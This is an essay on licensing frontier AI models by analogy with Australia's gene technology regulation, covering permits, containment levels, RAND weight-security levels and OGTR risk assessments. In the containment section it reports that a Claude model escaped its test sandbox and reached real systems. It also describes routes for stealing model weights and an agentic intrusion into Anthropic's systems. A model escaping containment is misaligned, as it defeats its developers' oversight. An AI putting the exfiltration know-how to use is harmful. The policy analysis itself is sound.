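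A permit is for work whose risks the Regulator already knows how to manage with standard conditions, but which still requires a check that the applicant is suitable. One proposed class covers field trials of plant species that the Regulator has authorised before, perhaps including cotton, canola, wheat and banana. The conditions, such as minimum distances from other crops and a ban on using the harvest in food, would come from earlier licences. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Summary of Authorisation Pathways*, the Regulator would have 30 business days to decide, with no public consultation. Most licences would take at least 90 business days.

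The permit is probably the most useful part of the reform for AI. Many new AI products are modified versions of existing models, much as a new canola line is a modified version of a familiar crop. If a regulator had already assessed the original model, a company that trained it further for legal work, for example, could get a permit on standard conditions. The proposed field-trial class would also let the Regulator exclude particular characteristics, even in a familiar species. An AI regulator could likewise exclude further training on virology or hacking.

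The reform would also create "designated dealings", which would need a licence even if they seemed to fit a lighter class. They include work with gene drives, genetic elements that can spread through a wild population because offspring inherit them more often than usual. The government has published a guide for people who want to work with gene drives (OGTR, 2026). Such a list is a sensible safeguard in any system that sorts activities by class, because the people who write the class descriptions will not foresee every combination.

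Another proposed change would base the procedure for assessing a licence application on how novel and risky the organism is, whether the work is contained, and how tightly the applicant controls it, rather than on whether the work involves release. The present division works well enough for greenhouses and fields, but clinical trials already fit it poorly, and AI models would fit it even less well.

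Most of the 50 submissions to the consultation supported the main changes, including the risk tiers and permits, according to the department's June 2026 summary of responses. Some respondents worried about the proposed 12 months between the law's passage and its start. CropLife (2026) complained about duplicated assessment and the gradual expansion of what the scheme regulates.

Progress has been slow. The government consulted on a draft bill from September to November 2024, and ministers from all the Australian governments were to consider a revised version before it went to Parliament (Gene Technology Ministers' Meeting, 2025). In June 2026 the scheme's website still listed finishing the bill, getting the ministers' endorsement and introducing it to Parliament as future steps, and officials were still drafting the regulations. With the planned 12-month delay, the new classes could not apply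 before the second half of 2027, almost nine years after the review that recommended them. If an AI law fixed its classes in statute, they could be several generations of models out of date by the time a legislature amended them. The Australian reform would reduce this problem by letting the Regulator write the technical details into rules, within limits set by the Act and the regulations.

### The same classes applied to AI

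A developer takes an AI model through a series of activities that correspond, more or less closely, to the Australian classes.

| AI activity | Closest Australian class | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Small training runs | Exempt dealing | A small run can still be dangerous if the data are |
| Large training runs below the frontier | Notifiable low-risk dealing | Australian notice can come too late |
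| Frontier training run | Contained-work licence | The result is harder to predict |
| Internal use | Contained-work licence | The model can act, and can help to build its successor |
| Limited external access | Limited and controlled release | Few: the developer can end access |
| General access through an interface | Commercial release | The developer keeps control of the model, unlike a seed company |
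| Release of weights | GMO Register | No long record under licence comes first |

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to train a model called Heron with 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure used in the earlier example. The thresholds and quantities that follow are only illustrations.

The company begins with hundreds of small experiments, each using less than a thousandth of Heron's computation. These are exempt. The company checks them against published criteria and keeps a record, but does not need permission. The criteria have to cover more than size, so a small run on data about how to make pathogens more transmissible would be a designated activity and need a licence.

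The next activity is training a pilot model with a tenth of Heron's computation. An internal committee, the counterpart of a biosafety committee, confirms that the run fits a notifiable class and that the company's security meets the standard for that class. The company then notifies the regulator before training starts. Notifying the regulator afterwards may be acceptable for routine laboratory work, but a pilot model could be obsolete before an Australian-style deadline arrived. The "pre-notified" dealings in the Australian reform are a better precedent, because an organisation must report them before it begins.

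The company needs a licence to train Heron itself. The regulator bases its decision on a forecast of what Heron will be able to do, drawn mainly from the pilot. The licence sets a maximum amount of computation and requires the company to protect the weights strongly and pause for tests at agreed points. It authorises only training and testing, so staff cannot use a half-trained Heron for their ordinary work.

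Anthropic recently faced a decision of this kind, although no law required one. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. The example indicates that a developer can pause before a large run without abandoning it. However, Anthropic chose the standard and will judge whether the standard has been met, whereas under a licence the regulator would do both.

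Once training ends, the company has to apply again before its staff and automated systems can use Heron. The regulator can now test the finished model rather than rely only on a forecast. A first licence for internal use might allow 200 copies to work on a list of permitted tasks, require the company to record everything they do, and bar them from changing the systems that monitor them. After a month without serious incidents, the company could apply to run more copies.

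Limited external access comes next and closely resembles a field trial. The Australian consultation paper defines a trial's limits by its scope, scale, locations and duration, and by the skills of the people who may take part. For Heron, the licence could limit access to 50 organisations that the company has vetted, for 90 days, with no permission to train the model further. Controls on spread would include keeping the weights on the company's servers. The company would report what users tried to do and how often the safeguards failed, which would give the regulator evidence that no laboratory test can provide.

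The regulator then decides whether to allow general access through an interface. The conditions at this stage cover safeguards against misuse, incident reports, and the company's ability to withdraw the model quickly. They should also state which changes need a new assessment, such as giving Heron tools to control other computers. The Australian equivalent would be a commercial release, which is harder to reverse.

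The company might finally ask to publish Heron's weights. Anyone could then run or alter the model without a licence holder overseeing them, so the closest Australian comparison is the GMO Register. The glyphosate-tolerant canola was added to the Register after two decades under licence, whereas a model whose weights are published at launch has no such period of oversight first. Nobody can recall published weights, so the regulator would have to assess Heron as if users had already removed its safeguards. A good record from when Heron was available only through an interface would be weak evidence, because the safeguards were in place throughout.

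Two of the less common Australian classes would also be useful for AI. An emergency determination could let a government use an unreleased model for six months to repair software that attackers were exploiting. The inadvertent-dealing licence would suit a developer whose notified training run produces a much more capable model than anyone forecast. The developer would have a model it had no licence to make, and a temporary licence would let it secure and test the model while the regulator decided what to do with it. Inadvertent dealings are likely to be more common with AI than with GMOs, because developers predict dangerous capabilities poorly.

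Seven stages may seem too many for a company that releases several models a year, so the regulator could combine some of them in one licence, with points at which the company must stop and wait for approval. There is still a case for licensing training separately from later stages, because by the end of training the company has spent most of the money and will press hard for permission to use the model. The regulator will find it harder to give in if the training licence already states which test results would rule out internal use.

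### Is internal use contained work or release?

Suppose the company wants to run 5,000 copies of Heron as automated researchers that write code, design experiments and train other models. This looks like contained work under the Australian definition, because the weights stay on the company's servers and no outsider uses the model.

But the rule for clinical trials gives a better test. A trial's class depends on whether the organism can leave the participants' bodies, even if every injection takes place in a secure ward. Heron's class should likewise depend on whether it can act outside the company's systems. Copies that can send messages to strangers or rent computers elsewhere are more like a patient who sheds a virus. The regulator should treat internal use as contained work if the company has closed those routes and an inspector has checked them. Otherwise, it should treat internal use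 as a release, even if few people know that the model exists.

A developer's internal use of an AI model would not be low-risk just because it was classed as contained. In Australia, contained work with gene drives always needs a licence, and so does much contained work with dangerous pathogens. A GMO generally needs closer scrutiny once it leaves the laboratory, but an AI model may be most dangerous during internal use, when testers know least about it and it has access to the company's code and perhaps to its own weights. A law that applied only when a model reached the public would not cover this stage.

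Containment also does not address the danger that automated researchers can speed up the development of a more capable model, which can then speed up the one after it. Modified organisms do not design their successors, but gene law does cover descendants that inherit a modification. An AI law could similarly require a new classification for any model that Heron helped to train. The regulator would then have to classify each successor, but this would not by itself slow the rate at which successors arrived.

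Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a separate rule for this problem. One of his five principles for legislation is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI models that build their own successors without human involvement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the details. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step. No one could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. As an experiment, Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

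Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time such waits would gain. In their model, a 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress would delay fully automated AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by a median of about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are uncertain, and the estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule would apply to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

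That assumption matters because if the wait applies only to a "significantly" more capable model, a company could improve its automated researchers a little each week and never trigger it. Someone would also have to decide which work counts as improving future models. Amodei points out that AI companies have long used their models for mundane jobs, such as writing code to filter data, and few people would want to ban those for three months.

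A waiting period has a clear advantage over a licence because nobody has to judge whether the model is safe. Its disadvantage is that it ends on schedule whatever testers have found. It would work better as a condition of the licence for internal use. Heron could do ordinary office and security work from the first day, but could not join research on its successor until the waiting period had ended and the regulator had approved the test results. Fourteen days is probably too short for outside testers to examine a new frontier model thoroughly, but it is enough to practise the procedure.

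Lifland and colleagues are more sceptical of decisions about individual models. They would rather limit the computation that companies spend on AI research than block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety measures. They expect decisions about blocking to be inevitably contested while the science of risk assessment is so weak, though they still want the government to have the power to block. If assessors cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one, a limit on computation is the better rule because it does not require them to. But assessors can already check how well a company protects its model weights and whether it monitors its automated researchers, and those checks alone would justify a licence for internal use.

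### Too many uses to license

A common objection to licensing AI is that a frontier model has no fixed list of uses. The same model may draft contracts, tutor children, control machinery and write malware, and if each use needed a licence, the regulator would never finish.

Under the Australian scheme, a commercial licence for canola covers growing and transporting it, and the Regulator does not license each farm or each buyer of the oil. Heron would similarly need a few decisions about who could have access to it and under what safeguards. A hospital that used it to read scans would deal with the medical device regulator, as it would for any other software.

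The pending reform would cover uses more directly by widening the definition of dealing to include any use of a GMO, even when the use is not part of another dealing. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing recognised that this could duplicate other regulators' work, so it proposed that the Regulator should not have to consider certain risks that other laws already cover, such as the risks to patients from a medicine that the medicines regulator assesses. An AI licensing law would need a similar exclusion from the start. The licensing authority could then concentrate on dangers that no sector's regulator is responsible for, such as models that help with biological weapons or evade their developer's control.

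The objection still partly holds. A herbicide-tolerant crop poses much the same risks from farm to farm, apart from differences in climate and neighbouring plants. The risk from a general-purpose model depends much more on who uses it and for what purpose. Approving Heron for general access therefore means approving the company's ability to detect and stop harmful uses, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The conditions of approval would have to require continued monitoring, and the decision would be less certain than one about a crop.

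Frequent changes to a model may be harder to administer than its many uses. About half of the 941 approvals that the Regulator granted in 2024–25 were variations to existing authorisations. Nearly all of those concerned certified facilities, and only 43 changed a contained-work or release licence. AI developers alter their deployed models far more often than seed companies alter a crop, so an AI regulator could receive thousands of requests to vary a few dozen licences. It would need to decide in advance which updates a developer could make freely, which required notice, and which had to wait for a new assessment.

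## Containment levels and certified facilities

The class of a dealing largely determines where it may take place. Most notifiable low-risk dealings use the two lower grades of facility, physical containment levels 1 and 2 (PC1 and PC2). OGTR usually requires PC2 or higher for licensed contained work, though a clinical trial can use a suitable hospital instead. The Regulator certifies a facility separately from approving the work done in it, so a laboratory can run many projects under one certificate. AI companies have also adopted numbered levels, partly in imitation of biology, but no regulator certifies them.

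### What each level adds

The Australian levels run from PC1 to PC4 and correspond broadly to the biosafety levels that American laboratories use. They also follow four risk groups, which classify microorganisms by how severe a disease they cause, how easily they spread and whether a treatment exists. OGTR's *Guide to Physical Containment Levels and Facility Types* (2013) explains which organisms and dealings belong in each kind of facility.

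| Level | Typical organisms | Building and equipment | Staff and waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | Microbes unlikely to cause disease; many modified laboratory mice | An enclosed room with surfaces that are easy to clean | Basic training; staff kill any GMOs in waste before disposal |
| PC2 | Microbes that cause treatable disease, such as most *Salmonella* | Restricted access, hand-washing facilities, and a ventilated safety cabinet for work that creates infectious droplets | Training in the facility's own rules; usually an autoclave, which kills organisms with pressurised steam |
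| PC3 | Microbes that cause serious disease, often through the air, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | An airlock, lower air pressure inside than outside, filtered exhaust air, and a room that staff can seal and fumigate | Training specific to the organism; waste goes through an autoclave at the facility |
| PC4 | Microbes that cause severe disease with few or no treatments, such as Ebola virus | An isolated building or zone, with air-supplied suits or fully sealed cabinets | Extensive supervised training; staff shower on leaving, and the facility treats even its waste water |

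A PC2 laboratory looks much like any other, and its safety depends mainly on people closing doors, using the cabinet and cleaning up properly. A PC3 facility gives more protection when someone makes a mistake. If a worker drops a flask, the facility's lower air pressure draws air inwards through any gap, and its filters clean the air that leaves.

Modifying an organism can change the containment level it needs. Adding a gene for a powerful toxin to a harmless bacterium can raise the level, while removing the genes that a virus needs to multiply can lower it.

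### Weakened organisms and confined fields

Scientists can also use biological containment, which builds the containment into the organism by using a strain that cannot survive or reproduce outside the laboratory. After the 1975 Asilomar meeting, the American microbiologist Roy Curtiss and colleagues made a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that could not build its cell wall without a particular chemical. Laboratories supplied the chemical, but the human gut does not contain it. The NIH's 1976 guidelines required that no more than about one in 100 million cells of such a strain keep the inserted DNA alive in a natural environment. For some experiments, a laboratory that used a strain weakened in this way could use a lower level of physical containment.

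Australia still relies on this method. Much exempt work uses approved laboratory strains with a long record of safe use, and viruses that cannot multiply often need less containment than those that can.

Field trials depend on confinement, which is looser than containment and allows leaks that would lose a PC3 laboratory its certificate. OGTR sets the measures to suit the trial's size and scope. A licence might require a minimum distance from related crops, a fence to keep out livestock, and clean machinery. After the harvest, the company may have to destroy leftover plants and return for a year or more to remove any that sprout from fallen seed. Wind can still carry pollen and birds can still take grain, so these measures aim to make escape rare and to catch the escapes that still happen.

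### How the Regulator certifies a facility

The Act lets the Regulator certify a facility to a given level if it meets published guidelines. The applicant chooses a level and a facility type, such as a laboratory, animal house or plant house, because OGTR's *Containment facility requirements* provides separate guidelines for each. Facilities used only for exempt dealings don't need a certificate but must still meet some minimum standards, according to *Which containment level is required for which dealing?*, UNSW's guide for its researchers.

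According to OGTR's *Guidance for certification of a PC3 facility* (2022), a facility must meet certain requirements, mostly about the building, before it is certified. The certificate holder must then keep to conditions, mostly about how people use the facility, for as long as the certificate lasts. OGTR's *Application checklist for PC2 Laboratories* (2021) tells applicants who cannot meet a requirement to report the shortfall and suggest another way of managing it.

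Australia had 2,309 certified facilities on 30 June 2025, fewer than the number of notifiable dealings alone. If facilities were not certified separately from projects, the Regulator would have to examine the same airlock again for each new project.

The rule on autoclaves shows how specific the conditions can be. Since December 2022 the PC3 guidelines have made clear that the holder must validate each autoclave by showing that it consistently reaches specified physical conditions for each type of load. This matters because steam heats a tray of glassware faster than a tightly packed bag of soil. The machine's gauge may show the right temperature while the middle of the bag is still cool enough for organisms to survive. OGTR is extending the condition to every level of facility and to its rules on transport, storage and disposal.

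An AI regulator could certify a data centre in a similar way, and developers who rent computing power there could share the building owner's certificate. But the developer's staff hold accounts and passwords that the owner does not control. The regulator would therefore need a second certificate for the developer's practices, including who can access the model weights and how quickly departing employees lose access.

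The autoclave rule suggests how to test both. Owning a monitoring system, like owning an autoclave, is little evidence that it works. An inspector could plant a file of fake weights and have a team try to remove it by every plausible route, such as an administrator's account, a supplier's software update, or an AI agent already working inside the company. The company would pass only if it stopped every attempt.

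### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In September 2023 Anthropic published a voluntary policy with a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on biosafety levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy matched levels of capability to required protections, and the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place in time. At first ASLs described both models and safeguards. From October 2024 they described only safeguards, which made them more like PC levels, since PC2 describes the laboratory rather than the bacterium.

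ASL-3, which Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, is the level that matters most today. It combines security for the weights with safeguards against misuse, especially by people seeking chemical or biological weapons. The security is meant to stop attackers such as criminal hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded sophisticated insiders and employees recruited or coerced by a foreign state. The company reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, and that a widely shared trick for bypassing the safeguards would give dangerous help to far more people.

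Anthropic no longer defines future AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in advance. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, keeps the ASLs as names for existing protections but calls a fixed list of future controls "overly rigid". Instead, it lists four capabilities and states what a developer should be able to argue once a model has them.

| Capability | What the protections should withstand | What Anthropic itself plans |
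|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Well-funded teams | At least ASL-3, covering more uses |
| Sabotage by a widely used model with access to sensitive systems | The model itself | Publish its monitoring practices and its estimate of the risk |
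| Automating or greatly accelerating research, including AI research | Leading states, the company's own staff up to the chief executive, and the model itself | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, and outside review |

The middle column is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to meeting it alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A legal requirement would remove much of that excuse, at least among companies under the same regulator. The policy concludes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether it is good enough. The Regulator already does something close to this for biological laboratories.

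### RAND's security levels for weights

The think tank RAND developed a more precise scale for protecting model weights from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a company could probably stop. The report identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

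| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
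| SL5 | The most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

ASL-3 is probably near SL3 on RAND's scale, but weaker against insiders. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale directly, recommending SL2 for models that could help substantially with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework set its own security standard for models with "High" capability.

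These targets do not show how well any company protects its weights. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that companies do not publicly state their level on RAND's scale. The speaker also says that developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops, although this was becoming rarer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the highest level, SL5, into requirements for a data centre. A licensing law that required SL5 now would probably stop all frontier training, because no company is known to meet it.

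### Three things to contain

Containment for AI could mean protecting a model's weights from theft, limiting who may use the model and for what, or limiting what the model can do by itself. Anthropic's levels have covered all three to some degree, while RAND's cover only theft.

Protecting the weights is the AI safeguard most like running a sealed laboratory. A company keeps something dangerous behind a barrier, restricts who can go in, and checks what comes out. In 2024, Anthropic described plans for ASL-3 that included allowing temporary access to the weights only with another employee's approval, and using fake weights as bait for intruders. It has since also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which works somewhat like an airlock.

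Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, has 500 billion parameters that take up two bytes each. Its weights fill about a terabyte, or 10<sup>12</sup> bytes. If data can leave at no more than one megabyte (10<sup>6</sup> bytes) a second, a thief needs

10<sup>12</sup> / 10<sup>6</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut this to about three days, though the model would lose some quality. The company would still have time to notice the theft if someone is watching and the thief has found no other way to get the weights out.

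Protecting model weights differs from containing organisms in a laboratory in two important ways. First, laboratory containment guards against accidental escape, whereas a thief looks for the weakest point. Australia deals with the theft of dangerous microbes under a separate law on security-sensitive biological agents, so PC levels alone would be an incomplete template. Second, a thief can copy weights without removing them, so a company that checks its storage will find nothing missing.

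Once the public can send requests to a model, the company limits its use through access rules, automatic filters on requests and answers, and investigation of suspicious accounts. These limits are closer to the confinement of a field trial than to that of a laboratory, because the licence holder in a field trial accepts some contact with the outside and watches for trouble. Even perfect security around the weights would not stop a customer from getting dangerous advice through the ordinary service.

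During testing, developers run a model in a closed computing environment called a sandbox, which limits the model's actions much as a laboratory contains an organism. In a July 2026 notice, Anthropic's *Security* page reports three cases in which this containment failed and a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. The weights did not need to leave the company for this to happen. The resemblance to a laboratory weakens when a company puts a model to work, because an agent that writes software or handles email has to act on the outside world to be useful.

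Biological containment also has an AI counterpart. A developer can leave material on pathogens out of the training data, or train the model to refuse certain requests. Refusals are a poor substitute for a strain engineered not to survive outside the lab, because someone who holds the weights can usually train them away with little compute. Leaving out the data is more promising, since that person would then have to teach the model the missing material. Neither method helps much when the danger comes from general skills, such as planning, writing code and finding flaws in software.

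### The intrusion of October 2026

A 2026 test of Anthropic's security indicates how much a certificate would have to cover. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, ran the test under a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's security. It disclosed on 26 October that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, some of them about Anthropic's advanced models.

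Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached a limited set of systems, but said they never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The two companies disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral disclosed all its testing. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, also reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to a supplier's.

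The outcome is some evidence that Anthropic separates its weights from its office systems, but it is not strong evidence that the weights are safe. Neither article reports that the agents made a sustained attempt to reach the weights, and a state agency would have had more time and no reason to report what it found.

Certification of an AI facility would have to cover every system that could lead to the weights, including those that suppliers run. The Regulator can reasonably ignore a biological laboratory's payroll office, since no virus will escape through it, but an AI company's personnel records help an attacker choose which employee to deceive or recruit. An IT tool may also be able to install software on the laptop of someone with access to the weights. Anthropic's policy already lists central control of third-party applications and software updates among the likely precautions against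 opportunistic theft.

Developers also have secrets about how to train a model well, and a rival who learns them may not need the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five further levels for protecting such knowledge and identifies 44 ways to steal it. A company cannot lock this knowledge in one place as it can a file, because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some of it can leak in a short conversation. Certifying facilities could reduce these leaks but not guarantee containment.

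### Choosing a level before the model exists

One objection to borrowing biology's numbered containment levels is that they make AI security look more precise than it is. A biologist usually picks a level from known facts about an organism, but an AI developer has to secure the building while the model's capabilities are only a forecast.

Biologists, too, sometimes wrongly predict what a modified organism will do. In 2001 scientists in Canberra reported that they had added a gene for an immune-system protein to the mousepox virus while researching how to control mice by making them infertile. The modified virus killed mice from a strain that normally resists mousepox, including some that the team had vaccinated. The researchers knew both the virus and the gene but had not foreseen what the combination would do. Regulators accept that risk because such surprises are uncommon and the parent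 organism is normally a good guide to how its modified descendants will behave.

AI developers have trouble assigning a level even after training a model. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model needed that level, but could no longer rule it out. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 remained below its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that it was becoming harder to be confident of this and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. So the objection is largely right about the evidence. Levels can still be useful, because someone must decide how well to protect the weights in any case, and it is better to choose a rough level early than to wait for a precise one and risk the weights being stolen first.

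It is safer to start a model at a high containment level, because raising the level later may be too late. When a laboratory finds that an organism is more dangerous than expected, staff can move it to a better facility or destroy it, usually before anything has escaped. A company that discovers the same about a model can strengthen its security, but this will not retrieve a copy that an intruder took the week before. A regulator could therefore set Heron's level one higher than its predecessor's test results and the planned computation suggest. Tests during training could raise the level further, and the company would have to pause if it had no facility certified to the higher level. Lowering the level after reassuring results would be easy. The extra level would cost money and slow down researchers, who would wait longer for access to their own model.

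AI security levels can also go out of date, a problem that PC levels mostly avoid. Steam at 121 °C will kill the same bacteria next year as it does now, but a defence that stops a criminal gang today may fail once the gang has better AI agents. Cathedral's agents needed less than 12 hours, and the next ones may be faster. RAND's scale allows for this in principle because it defines each level by the attacker rather than by a list of equipment. A certificate based on the scale would have to expire quickly, perhaps after a year, and to renew it the holder would have to withstand a new attack by current models.

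## Public risk assessment before release

A certified laboratory protects the public by containing organisms. When someone wants to release one, the Regulator has to work out what it would do outside and show the public the reasoning before deciding. That reasoning goes into a risk assessment and risk management plan, which OGTR writes for every contained-work and release application. Yusoff says these plans are usually 40 to 80 pages long.

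### From application to licence

An application for a commercial release goes through six steps, within a statutory time limit:

1. The applicant's own biosafety committee reviews the application before OGTR receives it.
2. OGTR asks governments, federal agencies, local councils and its technical advisory committee which risks the plan should cover.
3. OGTR writes a draft plan, including draft licence conditions.
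4. OGTR publishes the draft, and anyone may comment for at least 30 days, according to the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Public consultation*. The governments, agencies and committee advise again.
5. OGTR revises the plan, and the Regulator issues or refuses the licence.
6. OGTR publishes the final plan, with a summary of the submissions and its replies.

Under the Act, the Regulator may issue a licence only if satisfied that its conditions can manage any risks to people and the environment. The Regulator must also consider whether the applicant is suitable, which covers relevant convictions, revoked permits and the capacity to comply.

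Field trials skip the early round of advice but still go out for public comment. Neither round is compulsory for contained work. Yusoff writes that the Regulator must consult the technical committee on every dealing, but according to the Gene Technology Technical Advisory Committee's *GTTAC Communiqué* (2025), consultation is optional for contained work. Most of the committee's members are scientists, such as immunologists and crop specialists, but it also includes a lay member and a member of the separate ethics committee. It met seven times in 2024–25.

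In the European Union, the applicant writes the environmental risk assessment for a release and the authorities evaluate it. In Australia, an official with no product to sell writes the assessment, although most of the data still come from the applicant.

### Reasoning from the parent organism

The method comes from the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Risk Analysis Framework* (2009), which the office replaced with a new edition in 2013. Assessors begin with the parent organism (the unmodified plant, animal or microbe) and ask what the modification changes. They don't have to assess the dangers of canola from scratch, because farmers have grown it for decades. The OECD uses the term "familiarity" for this knowledge of how a crop flowers, reproduces and responds to breeding, which lets assessors draw on earlier experience.

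Assessors then propose risk scenarios, each a chain of events leading from a source of harm to the harm itself. Suppose a company modifies canola to survive drought. Seed might fall from a truck, grow on a roadside too dry for ordinary canola, spread into a reserve and crowd out native plants. The assessors check each link and drop the scenario if a link is implausible or the chain does not end in harm.

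Any scenario that survives this screening is a "substantive" risk. The assessors use words rather than numerical probabilities to grade its likelihood, from highly unlikely to highly likely, and its consequences, from marginal to major. A matrix combines the two grades into a risk level of negligible, low, moderate or high. If the risk needs treatment, OGTR writes licence conditions, such as covered trucks or a strip of bare ground around the field, to break the chain of events that could lead to harm.

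### Oxitec's mosquitoes

In November 2024 the OGTR announced that Oxitec Australia had applied, under application DIR 207, to sell modified *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes in Queensland, where the species spreads dengue. The mosquitoes carry a gene that kills females before they become adults but spares males, which do not bite. Customers would add water to a box of dried eggs, and the males that hatched would mate with wild females. The daughters would die and the sons would pass the gene to half of their own offspring, so regular releases would shrink the local population.

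The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's draft plan, *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan (Consultation version) for DIR 207* (2025), sets out six scenarios.

| Harm | Proposed chain of events | Main reasons for dismissing it |
|---|---|---|
| Illness in people | A modified female survives and bites someone, who reacts to the new proteins | Females should die as larvae; the proteins are not toxic |
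| More dengue or similar disease | A surviving female picks up a virus and spreads it | Females should die; local transmission is uncommon |
| More dengue | The releases reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry *Wolbachia*, a bacterium already used in Queensland to block dengue | The gene dies out without new releases; fewer females means less transmission |
| Poisoned animals | Animals eat the eggs, larvae or males | Feeding studies found no harm |
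| Poisoned animals | A surviving female bites an animal | The proteins are unlikely to reach a mosquito's saliva |
| A disturbed ecosystem | *Aedes aegypti* or a related species becomes scarce | No known predator or plant depends on *Aedes aegypti*; crosses with other species produce no viable young |

OGTR tests a risk scenario step by step, and in the illness scenario it found evidence against several steps. A female could survive if she hatched in water containing enough tetracycline, an antibiotic that switches the lethal gene off, or if a mutation disabled the gene. OGTR judged that tetracycline levels in the environment were probably too low, and noted that the inserted genes had stayed stable for 49 generations. It then considered what would happen if a female survived anyway. Oxitec had fed mice the amount of one new protein found in about 18 million mosquitoes, and the amount of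 the other found in 1.6 million, and found no toxicity.

None of the six scenarios passed screening, so OGTR never used the matrix. It rated the overall risk negligible, which the Framework defines as insubstantial, with no present need for action to reduce it. The draft licence therefore contained no measures to treat a specific risk. It required Oxitec to report unintended effects immediately and to submit annual reports, and let anyone carry out the permitted dealings.

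In the plan, OGTR openly acknowledged gaps in its knowledge. The trials in Brazil had lasted roughly a year, and nobody had released the mosquitoes in Australia. OGTR said the long-term effect of steady suppression on the local ecosystem was unknown. It also wrote that there were no studies of how the release affected other mosquitoes, although an earlier passage cites monitoring of one competing species in Brazil. Under OGTR's procedures, significant uncertainty can justify requiring a licence holder to monitor specific indicators of harm, but OGTR set no indicators. This is the weakest step in the plan, because regular counts of other mosquito species near the release sites would have addressed the lack of studies that OGTR had identified.

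In a fact sheet for the public, *Risk Assessment Considerations* (2025), the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator (OGTR) stated more simply that the mosquitoes "cannot breed with other species". In the plan, OGTR had written that it was unknown whether they could produce fertile young with Australia's most common mosquito, and had inferred from a closer relative that this was very unlikely.

### Where the parent organism misleads

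Oxitec built its strain from mosquitoes collected in Mexico and kept in Britain since 2006. They differ genetically from Queensland's mosquitoes and probably carry different microbes, which might affect how well they transmit viruses. OGTR mentioned these differences but excluded them from the assessment because gene technology had not caused them. It left them to the agencies responsible for biosecurity, wildlife imports and pesticides.

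The exclusion mattered to critics such as Perran Ross, a mosquito scientist at the University of Melbourne who did not oppose genetic modification in general. GMWatch's *Oxitec withdraws application to release its GM mosquitoes in Australia* (2025) reproduces his warning that a foreign strain might bring in genes for insecticide resistance. OGTR reported that standard insecticides still killed the modified mosquitoes, which partly addresses his concern, but it treated the spread of the strain's other genes into the wild population as outside its remit.

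Australian law thus uses the parent organism both as a baseline for assessing the GMO and as a limit on what assessors may consider. The comparison is useful, but the limit is safe only if another agency examines whatever the Regulator leaves out, as several agencies were required to do with the mosquitoes. An AI licensing authority could not usually count on other agencies to do this, so when it compares a new model with an older one, it should also assess the dangers they share.

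### What happened to the application

Consultation on the draft plan ran from 14 May to 7 July 2025. On 3 June the technical committee agreed that OGTR had identified all plausible risk scenarios and had drafted appropriate conditions. It asked only that the plan state how much tetracycline the females would need to survive.

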